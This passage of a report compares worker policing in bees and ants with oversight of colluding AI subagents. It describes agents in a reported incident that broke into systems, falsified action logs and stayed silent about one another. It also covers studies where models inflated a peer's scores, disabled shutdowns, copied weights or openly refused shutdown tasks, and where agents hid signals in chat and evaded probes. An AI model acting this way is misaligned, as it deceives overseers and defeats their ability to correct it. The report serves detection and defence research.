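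Some Cape workers also enter other colonies, and one lineage specialises in invading those of a neighbouring African subspecies. These bees activate their ovaries even when a queen is present, fill the colony with copies of themselves and do no work, and the colony eventually dies. Wenseleers and Van Oystaeyen compare similar cheats in clonal ants to the rare cancers that spread from one mammal to another. Cape bees still do a little policing, which may help them remove the eggs of unrelated invaders.

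Policing is also impossible where workers can't reach the offender. If queens and workers are the same size and grow up in sealed cells, as in some stingless bees, workers can't stop a larva from developing into a queen, and the colony raises more queens than it can use.

### Punishing a challenger

Eating an egg takes away what the layer would have gained but doesn't otherwise harm her. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers punish the offender herself. This species has no separate queen caste, and one mated, top-ranking worker lays the eggs. Thibaud Monnin and colleagues reported in 2002 that the top-ranking worker rubs a secretion from her sting onto a high-ranking nestmate who challenges her. Lower-ranking workers then seize the marked ant by her legs and antennae. They can hold her for days, and she often loses her rank.

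The top female couldn't restrain a strong challenger for that long while also laying eggs. Her helpers have their own reason to take part. If she is their mother and mated once, they are related to her offspring by 1/2 on average, but to a sister's offspring by only 3/8. A low-ranking worker is unlikely to become the next breeder, so she does better if her mother stays in place.

### What agents did about one another in July 2026

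OpenAI's agents also restrained one another at times, though on behalf of their group. One agent discovered that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might be social engineering, so it asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email on those grounds, and the first dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it had posted working Hugging Face login details the day before the main attack and then found a way to extract files from the company's server.

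Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to what other agents were doing. They found between three and six. None of these alerted a human or looked for a way to send a report. One came across exposed login details but reasoned that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face but decided it had no user to notify. Other agents raised concerns on the message board, as if it were a proper authority. One of them saw a private key in a log and called for urgent containment.

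The true number may be somewhat higher, because the AI agents that did the searching ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Even so, it is unlikely that everyone would have missed a successful warning to OpenAI's staff.

The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the agents may have kept quiet because they were already misbehaving. A report would also have drawn attention to the reporter's own cheating. An offender can still police others, as laying workers do when they eat their rivals' eggs, but those workers gain by doing so. An agent that exposed the board would have lost its best source of help with an impossible task.

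### Reporting to outsiders

Some models report wrongdoing without being asked. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* describes experiments in which agents came across staged misconduct while working on an assigned task. Some agents disclosed it to someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's knowledge. How often this happened varied widely between model families. Agents disclosed misconduct less often when their task was more complex, and more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally.

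The effect of task complexity may be relevant to the events of July 2026, when agents had spent days on very difficult tasks with no instruction to watch for misconduct by other agents. But emailing a regulator about a fraudulent company is different from reporting a group the agent itself belongs to.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, which it defines as breaking a duty of confidentiality to an organisation for the public good. A supplier scorer that told its orchestrator about another scorer's skewed scores would break no such duty, because the orchestrator is entitled to know. Developers can therefore encourage subagents to report to their orchestrator without settling the harder question of when an agent should bypass its user and report to a higher authority.

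### Shielding another model from shutdown

An agent that has to judge another may also cover for it. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* with scenarios set in a fictional AI company. They gave a "critic" agent a routine job that, done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, the critic marked 20 of the other agent's answers, most of them bad, and the company would retire any agent that scored below a threshold. In another, the critic had to clear files from a server that held the other model's weights. The researchers did not tell the critic to protect the other model in any scenario.

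All eight models tested sometimes protected other AI models. They raised a peer's failing scores, switched off its shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or graded it honestly only when they thought someone was watching. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when a peer was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

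Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. Refusing openly still gets in the way of the operator's decision, but it isn't subversion, because the operator knows about it and can give the job to someone else.

A general reluctance to harm a colleague, which may come from safety training, explains these results better than solidarity among AI models. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the study on five of the models and added an experiment on four models, in which the researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The critics protected the human about as much as the AI.

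The same replication found, as Potter and colleagues had, that critics were more protective of peers with a good record of cooperation, but the size of the effect was less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, their results changed too. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to what even the same model would do now, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the study.

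It is also unclear how much the critics understood. In transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, 99% of its chains of thought mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. However, another language model classified the chains of thought, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why models do this. Possible explanations in the paper include role-playing and patterns in the training data.

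The scenarios made the stakes for the other model unusually high and very clear. In the supplier example, a scorer stops running when it reports, however good its work is, so a checker would have less reason to protect it. The risk would grow if the company told the checker that it would permanently retire any scorer that failed. The checker might then pass a bad report, and the orchestrator would trust the scores more than if nobody had checked them.

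### What policing would require among subagents

A honey bee can inspect an egg and find a cue that identifies its source. The five supplier scorers usually can't see one another's reports. Even if the orchestrator shared the reports, a score of 7 for supplier A would look the same whether it was honest or skewed. But every scorer has read the same bids, so it could check whether they support the 7. It is better placed to do this than the orchestrator, which has seen only the summaries.

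The scorer would also need a reason to report other agents. Workers police because they gain genetically, whether by protecting closer relatives, removing rivals or keeping the colony productive. A scorer has no incentive to report unless its training or instructions supply one, such as the bounty for verified reports that *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes.

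Copies of one model may be especially poor at policing one another. If all five share an unreported preference for supplier B, each will tend to find the others' low scores for A reasonable. Cape bees have a similar difficulty, since workers have no genetic reason to object to one another's daughters. The clonal *Platythyrea* ants do police one another, but they can tell when a nestmate is trying to reproduce, whereas a scorer would first have to recognise a bias that it shares.

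Deterrence also depends on what happens to a subagent that is caught. Suppose a subagent gains 0.3 in training reward by inflating its report, with extra effort equivalent to 0.006 of reward. If the orchestrator only corrects the inflated reports that peers catch, a caught subagent just loses the 0.3. Inflating is then worthwhile unless peers catch it more than 98% of the time, because 2% of 0.3 is 0.006. This is close to the honey bee threshold because eating an egg also only cancels the gain. If a caught subagent loses a further 0.3, as a *Dinoponera* challenger loses her rank, peers need to catch inflation only about half the time. Neither outcome changes how later subagents behave unless the developer trains the model on it.

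## What an orchestrator or auditor can detect

Unlike an egg laid by a honey bee worker, a skewed supplier score carries no mark that identifies it. Evidence of skewing could come from the scorers' final results, messages, chains of thought, or activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An orchestrator normally sees only the results and the messages addressed to it. An auditor working for the operator can often read the other messages and the chains of thought too. Reading activations requires access to the running model, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

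### Final results

Subagents can hide their messages and reasoning, but they have to change the scores to change the decision. An auditor who knows what the scores should have been can therefore detect a bias from enough results, however the subagents arranged it.

Suppose the five scorers now mark suppliers out of 100. An honest score differs from the right one by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each scorer lowers supplier A's score by 4. The auditor subtracts the right score from each reported score and averages the differences. The standard error is the amount by which such an average typically varies by chance. For n scores with independent errors, the shift measured in standard errors is

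4 / (10 / √n)

Errors within a task may not be independent, since copies of one model may overrate or underrate the same supplier together. If the errors of any two scorers correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the five-score average on one task is

√(10²/5 × (1 + 4 × 0.5)) = √60 = 7.746

Dividing by √50 gives 1.095 for 50 tasks.

| Scores compared with the right answer | Standard error | Size of the 4-point shift, in standard errors |
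|---|---|---|
| Five subagents, one task | 4.472 | 0.9 |
| One subagent, 50 tasks | 1.414 | 2.8 |
| Five subagents, 50 tasks, independent errors | 0.632 | 6.3 |
| Five subagents, 50 tasks, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.095 | 3.7 |

An auditor can learn almost nothing from a single task, because honest scorers would produce a downward shift of 0.9 standard errors or more nearly one time in five. With fifty tasks, the auditor can detect the group even if errors are correlated, though the correlation raises the number of tasks needed to reach three standard errors from 12 to 34.

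A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for copies of one model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which three different companies built, had an average correlation of 0.56. When two judges differed only in the random seed used in training, their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families for a panel of 21 judges checking e-commerce labels. These studies measured errors in judging answers and labels, so the correlation for supplier scores could differ.

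Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. By the same formula, five scorers with errors correlated at 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent scorers.

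An auditor who ignores the correlation may also accuse honest subagents. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating 1,000 votes as independent gave a difference of 2.03 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Allowing for shared errors reduced it to 1.52.

This calculation requires knowing the right answers. Comparing the scorers with one another can expose only a minority, because a shift they all share leaves the spread of scores unchanged. If one of five scorers shifts its scores over 50 tasks, its gap from the average of the other four is 2.5 standard errors when errors are independent and 3.6 when they correlate at 0.5, because shared errors cancel out in the comparison. Using copies of one model therefore makes it easier to catch a single deviating scorer, though harder to catch a joint shift.

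The company could mix in cases with known answers, either past purchases it has already evaluated or invented suppliers designed to deserve a particular score. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. The test cases have to resemble real ones, because scorers that recognised them could score them honestly. They also have to include whatever triggers the bias. A shift of six standard errors still doesn't reveal its cause, because scorers that all misread the same kind of delivery table would also produce one.

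### Reports that contradict one another

An orchestrator that doesn't know the right answers can still compare reports that cover some of the same facts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well its models do this. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts described overlapping parts of that world, and one of them told lies that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

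As one scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. That rule works against one liar, but two scouts telling the same lie could use it to get an honest scout excluded. Anthropic tested only one liar, so Mythos 5 would probably do worse than 85% against scouts that collude.

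In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, most groups of agents had the opposite weakness and overlooked decisive facts that only one member held. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. If one scorer reports that supplier A's safety certificate looks forged and four don't mention it, the orchestrator can't tell from the reports whether the one is lying or the four missed it, so it would have to look at the certificate.

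### Messages

Messages can reveal an agreement before it affects a result, but colluders may say little in channels that others can read. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to push the worse option. When two or more members had these instructions, they also had a private channel.

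In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued publicly for their option before the vote. Most of those attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of all successful attempts. Collusion that changed the result therefore usually left a public trace, but the trace was often an argument that an honest member might also have made. In one run, a committee had to decide whether to fix security holes in a state's voting software before an election. A colluder publicly acknowledged the holes but argued that they would be hard to exploit. The message reads like an independent technical opinion, and only the private exchange shows that two members had agreed on the argument beforehand.

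Agents can also hide signals in ordinary conversation. In a blackjack experiment from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through casual table talk, using a code they had agreed on in private. Claude Sonnet read the public conversation after seeing examples of collusion from other tasks, and caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

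Access to the private channel helps an auditor, but COLOSSEUM found that agents often plan collusion in messages without carrying it out. The auditor also has to find the channel and understand its purpose. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff knew about a message board but didn't grasp its significance.

### Chains of thought

A scorer's chain of thought can show why it lowered a score when the score and the report may not. Chains of thought helped investigators of the July 2026 incident because the agents wrote openly in theirs about fooling the scorer. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions but, as Wijk and colleagues observe, didn't seem to try to manipulate their reasoning.

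In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record to show it running one command when it had really run another. All the cases found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a log of actions is accurate just because it looks more objective than a model's account of its reasoning.

Models also leave things out of their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight models that had followed misleading hints. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. An orchestrator that sees only its subagents' reports has the same limitation as that monitor, and an auditor who reads everything would still miss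 any influence omitted from both the reasoning and the answer.

Tacit coordination may leave even less written evidence. Rose and colleagues adapted an experiment in which two agents reviewed each other's work, but a bug stopped the agents from sending enough information to check it properly. The researchers counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents mentioned it in their written justifications and reflections in only two of those rounds. The researchers acknowledge that some agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

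Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation the model actually performed. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could by watching actions alone.

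Several of these conditions are weakening. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which can also do far more without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the July agents if it had been running, but it might do worse on newer models. Developers can also damage this evidence themselves, because training that penalises incriminating thoughts can teach a model to hide them while it continues to misbehave, as Davies and Bearman note.

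### Activations

A model's activations may contain information that never appears in its output. To use this information, researchers record activations from agents known to be colluding and from honest agents, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. They often report the probe's performance as AUROC, the probability that it gives a random colluding case a higher score than a random honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

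Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which two of the four agents had instructions to collude. On discussions of the same kind, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models tested. In the blackjack games, where Claude Sonnet had missed nearly half the colluding runs, one method detected all of them with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

The probes did much worse on other unfamiliar tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews and slanting news stories. The best method caught 38% of the collusion when false alarms were limited to 1%. Mohsin and Rahman recalculated this figure from the released data and got 17% to 23% for the best method on each model. They add that each test set had at most 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

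Mohsin and Rahman also found that the probes mostly detect whether an agent has received an instruction to collude, not whether it has decided to obey. Every colluder in the earlier benchmark had such an instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. When they added agents that received the instruction and refused, the original type of probe couldn't tell them from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

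A new probe trained with these refusers as honest examples separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the secret instructions from the text the model was processing. They trained another probe on agents that had all received the same instructions and had chosen for themselves whether to join in. This probe responds more to the agent's decision, but it catches fewer attempts.

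| Evidence | Detector | Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Public messages | Classifier that knows every member's stated position | 5% |
| Public messages | Better of two AI judges | 25% |
| Activations | Rose and colleagues' probe | 7% |
| Activations | Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |
| Activations | Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

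The 86% figure is for a probe used on agents that somebody had secretly instructed. If supplier B hid an instruction in its brochure, such a probe might flag all five scorers for having read it, including any that ignored it. The alarm would still be useful, because it would lead the company to the brochure.

If the scorers' bias came from training, there would be no instruction for a probe to detect. In the closest test, Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and left it out of every prompt. Both of their new probes ranked these agents well above honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.93, but neither worked as an alarm at the threshold set on the earlier runs. The probe trained with refusers caught every colluding group but also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest ones. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.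 Recalibrating the thresholds on honest runs of the new kind might help.

Probes have done worst at detecting collusion that agents were neither instructed nor trained to engage in. On the 480 rounds of peer review, three of Rose and colleagues' five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on data from the original version of that experiment. A simple classifier based on the agents' words scored 0.89 on the same data, because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

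Agents may also learn to evade probes. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and told the colluders to avoid it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody in these experiments had trained the agents to evade the probe, which would be a harder test.

### Innocent explanations and false alarms

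If subversion is rare, most alarms will be false even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a company runs 100,000 delegated jobs and subagents subvert 100 of them. A detector that catches 45% of cases with 1% false alarms would correctly flag 45 jobs and wrongly flag 999, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate can also rise when the work changes. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold to give 1% false alarms on committee discussions, then used it on code reviews and got 2.5%. When they set the threshold on code reviews and used it on committee discussions, they got 4%.

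Honest teamwork is particularly easy to mistake for collusion. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that looks for agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that refused to collude, 76% of agents using a private channel to check evidence honestly, and 19% of agents with no special instructions. Their own probe trained on choices also raised false alarms, which were worst for honest coordinators because the probe partly detects private agreement, whatever it is about.

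Copies of one model can look coordinated without any contact, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. Five scorers that use the same phrase to criticise supplier A may also have come up with it independently.

Subagents' accusations against one another can also be wrong. When Anthropic's agents had conflicting orders for the same codebase, all the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. An orchestrator that received their complaints would need to compare the agents' orders before blaming any of them.

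### When AI agents do the auditing

Large systems produce more evidence than people can read, so auditors delegate too. Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues obtained were millions of tokens long, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read them often managed several layers of subagents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to rely on much of it without checking it against the transcripts.

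The investigators warn that the analysis probably contains errors they didn't catch, since some of the ones they caught had gone unnoticed for some time. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could have made the July agents' motives look better than they were, or their organisation more impressive. Until their third visit, the investigators themselves mistook "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, for a stage of a project.

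The analysing agents might also have misled the investigators deliberately. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues worried that reading the transcripts could make it more likely to think of colluding with other agents. They noticed no specific lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

Some of their checks didn't depend on trusting the agents' judgement. For example, they tested whether their data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each one originated. Auditors could measure ordinary errors by planting transcripts that contain known misconduct and counting how many the AI agents report. A deceptive agent might report the planted cases and leave out real ones, so people would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts themselves.

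## Hierarchy designs that make collective subversion less likely

Operators can also try to prevent collective subversion by choosing who gives orders to whom, who can write to whom, how many agents take part, which models they run on and what they are rewarded for. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but on related problems, namely sabotage by one agent, collusion between equals and harmful orders from users. None of the experiments has subagents secretly working together against an orchestrator.

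### The shape of the hierarchy

Shen and colleagues tested whether a different structure would close the ethics gap between teams and single agents by randomly generating 90 versions of their simulated consultancy. Each had 3 to 16 agents, organized as a hierarchy, around a central hub, in a flat structure, or at random. The agents' roles and the number of colleagues they could email also varied. These differences had only small effects. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. Even a few of them made an otherwise well-behaved consultancy less ethical, without a comparable gain for the client.

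Anthropic got a similar result when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents running on two older models proposed 876 and 980 code changes and completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. Every agent had access to the same forum and code repository, so the chief executive had no special powers. An orchestrator with sole power to approve changes might have had more effect.

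*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that structure had much larger effects, but they differed across settings. The researchers gave harmful requests to systems running on GPT-4o and counted how often the systems completed them. In a "star", an orchestrator instructed four specialists that couldn't contact one another. In a "chain", each agent passed its output to the next. In a "mesh", agents wrote to one another directly, without a coordinator.

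| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful desktop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the browser specialists in the star complied because each received only a small step, such as a click, whereas every agent in the mesh could see the whole request. In the coding chain, a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop figures are less reliable because they range only from two to seven tasks out of 44.

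Better safety training largely removed the problem in two of the settings. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the roles, and none of the coding tasks. Llama 70B completed 27% of the browser tasks as a single agent and 42% with two specialists.

These agents were obeying a malicious user, so the experiment can't show which hierarchy design best prevents subagents from subverting their orchestrator. But it suggests that subagents seeing only fragments of a job are worse at noticing when something is wrong. A supplier scorer that has been told what the parts are for is better able to object to a bad brief or to another scorer's strange result.

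### Visible and hidden orchestrators

Subagents don't always know that they have an orchestrator. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared three arrangements in 365 runs with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a named leader and some had none. In the rest, one agent secretly edited and redistributed messages, which the others saw as automatic policy updates.

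In 180 of the runs, the agents discussed how to respond to increasingly coercive demands from an automated housing system. Fukui scored each group on a "dissociation" index, which rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. Among groups with long ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than those with a visible leader (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Groups with a visible leader did not differ significantly from groups with none.

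Fukui concludes that safety-critical systems should avoid invisible orchestrators, but the dissociation index is hard to interpret because it counts protective language as a sign of dissociation. Such language could equally show that agents were resisting the demands. Invisible orchestrators spent 44% of their actions on private monologue, compared with 11% for their workers, but perhaps only because their prompt told them that nobody knew they existed.

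In the other 185 runs, the groups reviewed a software specification. When it contained three planted errors, every group found at least one, whatever its structure. But the keyword-based scoring also registered a hit in all 60 runs without planted errors. The review therefore provides little evidence about whether hiding the orchestrator affects the quality of the work.

A better reason to make the orchestrator visible is that if its instructions reach the scorers as anonymous policy updates, a forged update from supplier B will look the same.

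### A final check

A team can also include an agent whose only job is to find and repair faults. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026), a fixed sequence of agents planned and wrote solutions to 164 short Python problems. In some runs, the agent writing the code had instructions to insert subtle bugs. The researchers then added a reviewer that looked for faults and a "fixer" that could rewrite the code.

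| Model (billions of parameters) | Problems solved with an honest engineer | With a saboteur | With a saboteur, a reviewer and a fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (4) | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 (27) | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Sabotage lowered the largest Qwen model's success rate by 53.7 percentage points without the fixer and by 0.6 points with it. The larger models were generally better at sabotage but also better at repairing the damage.

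All the agents in a run used the same model, so a checker doesn't need to run on a different model to catch sabotage. But this saboteur acted on instructions the checkers didn't have. If the supplier scorers' preference for B came from their weights, a checker with the same weights might share it.

McAllister and colleagues tested only one saboteur, on short problems and with models far smaller than today's best. A bug also makes a program fail, whereas a skewed supplier score can look reasonable. Review worked much less well in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where simple review-based measures did not close the ethics gap. One likely reason for the difference is that McAllister and colleagues' fixer had a clear standard to check against and the power to change the result.

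### Paying a checker to report

A checker could also side with the agents it checks. A standard economic model of this problem comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. Its three layers, restated in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (Wu, 2010), are a principal, who owns the organisation or buys what it produces, a supervisor, and an agent, who does the work. The agent knows how productive it is and can earn the same pay for less effort by pretending that the job is hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's productivity, which it can hide but can't forge.

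If the supervisor's report would cost the agent its advantage, the agent will pay up to the value of that advantage for silence. Let R be the supervisor's reward for reporting the proof and N its reward for reporting nothing. Let G be the total that everyone involved in the deception stands to lose from a report, and t the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor. The most that silence can be worth to the supervisor is then N + tG, so it will report if

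R ≥ N + tG

In the simplest case, t is 1, and the extra reward for reporting must at least match everything the colluders could offer.

Suppose three supplier scorers inflate their reports, and each gains 0.3 in training reward if nobody finds out. Their combined gain, G, is then 0.9. If a checker earns 0.2 for reporting nothing, it must earn at least 1.1 for exposing them. If the checker can use only a third of what they offer, 0.5 is enough.

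Punishing the scorers more severely increases the reward the checker needs to report honestly. If each scorer loses a further 0.3 when exposed, each has 0.6 at stake and G doubles to 1.8. With t at 1, the checker must then earn at least 2.0. Penalties make colluding less attractive, but they also give agents that have already colluded more reason to bribe the checker.

Subagents can't give one another training reward, but they can offer help, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Operators can make such favours less valuable by choosing a checker that has no other dealings with the scorers, doesn't work with them repeatedly and has no private channel to them. This reduces t, so a smaller reward for reporting is enough.

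The developer could replace wages with training reward for verified reports. Within a single deployment, an operator might offer extra computing budget or priority for later assignments, but these would motivate only a model that already acts as if it wanted them. No experiment has tested whether such incentives keep AI checkers honest.

A language model, unlike Tirole's supervisor, can easily invent an accusation, so the reward should depend on evidence the orchestrator can confirm, such as the page of supplier A's bid that contradicts a low score. Even then, a large reward might teach checkers to spend their effort on accusations instead of on the comparison.

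Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor not to look. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. An AI checker may approve work without reading it even if nobody bribes it, as some of Shen and colleagues' reviewers nearly did. An operator would therefore need to test the checker with reports that contain known faults.

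### Penalties that a program enforces

Subagents can't bribe an overseer that is an ordinary program. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used such a program to police simulated markets in which two firms, each run by a language model, decided how much of two products to supply. Firms in such a market can collude without exchanging messages if each concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival.

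The researchers compared firms under three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. Some firms had no rules against collusion, and others had a written ban in their prompts. For the third group, a program looked for signs of collusion in public market data and imposed penalties on a published schedule. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and could end in suspension. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn relief from the penalties.

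| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. Enforced penalties reduced collusion for all three models and all three pairings of different models.

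These results probably overstate how much competition improved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Both measures were also among the signs that triggered penalties. Firms received notices describing the kinds of behaviour the program monitored, so some may have learned to avoid those signs while still restraining competition. The researchers acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. Total profit fell by 16% compared with the market without rules, but fines may account for some of the fall.

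Instructions may still work in other settings, even though the written ban failed. The market firms were trying to maximise profit, which gave them a direct reason to ignore the ban. In OpenAI's tests after July 2026, the prompt and software of its coding product together cut break-ins sharply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that penalties should deter collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the gain from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected loss if it does. They chose the actual fines by comparing candidate schedules in trial runs. The best of the detectors for agents that had chosen for themselves to collude caught 45% of attempts. If a scorer gains 0.3 by colluding, it would have to lose at least 0.3/0.45, or 0.67, when caught. With a detector that catches only 5%, the loss would have to be 6. Each false alarm would then cost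 an honest scorer 6 as well, so severe penalties are a poor substitute for good detection.

In the simulated markets, the program had access to every firm's output, but a program that monitors supplier scores has no comparable public record to check those scores against unless the company supplies cases with known answers.

### Group size

A larger panel of scorers makes collusion harder to organise. With five scorers, three have to each take a point off supplier A to make B win; with 15 scorers and the same average scores, seven do. But a larger panel also makes a shared preference more likely to decide the result. If each scorer independently has a 60% chance of preferring B, a majority prefers B 68% of the time with five scorers and 98% of the time with 101.

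Interaction can have a similar effect even if the agents start with no preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose one of two words. Agents gained 100 points for matching and lost 50 for not matching, and each remembered its last five encounters. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and a Qwen model, and 11 pairs of words. For larger groups, the researchers simulated the agents using choice probabilities extracted from the models.

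GPT-4o agents initially had no preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72% of the time, and groups of 100 98.1% of the time. Groups of 1,000 always chose it. Some groups reversed their members' initial preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

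These agents earned points only by agreeing, and every group used a single model. Supplier scorers that never see one another's scores can't influence one another in this way. The risk would arise if the orchestrator asked them to discuss their scores until they agreed, and testing five scorers would then not show what 50 would do.

In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, single agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85, so most of the drop came with the move from one agent to a team. With Opus 4.5, however, scores declined as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

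### Mixing models

A queen who mates with many males gives her workers a reason to destroy one another's sons. Using different models for the subagents could make them less likely to share a bias, though it doesn't set them against one another in the same way.

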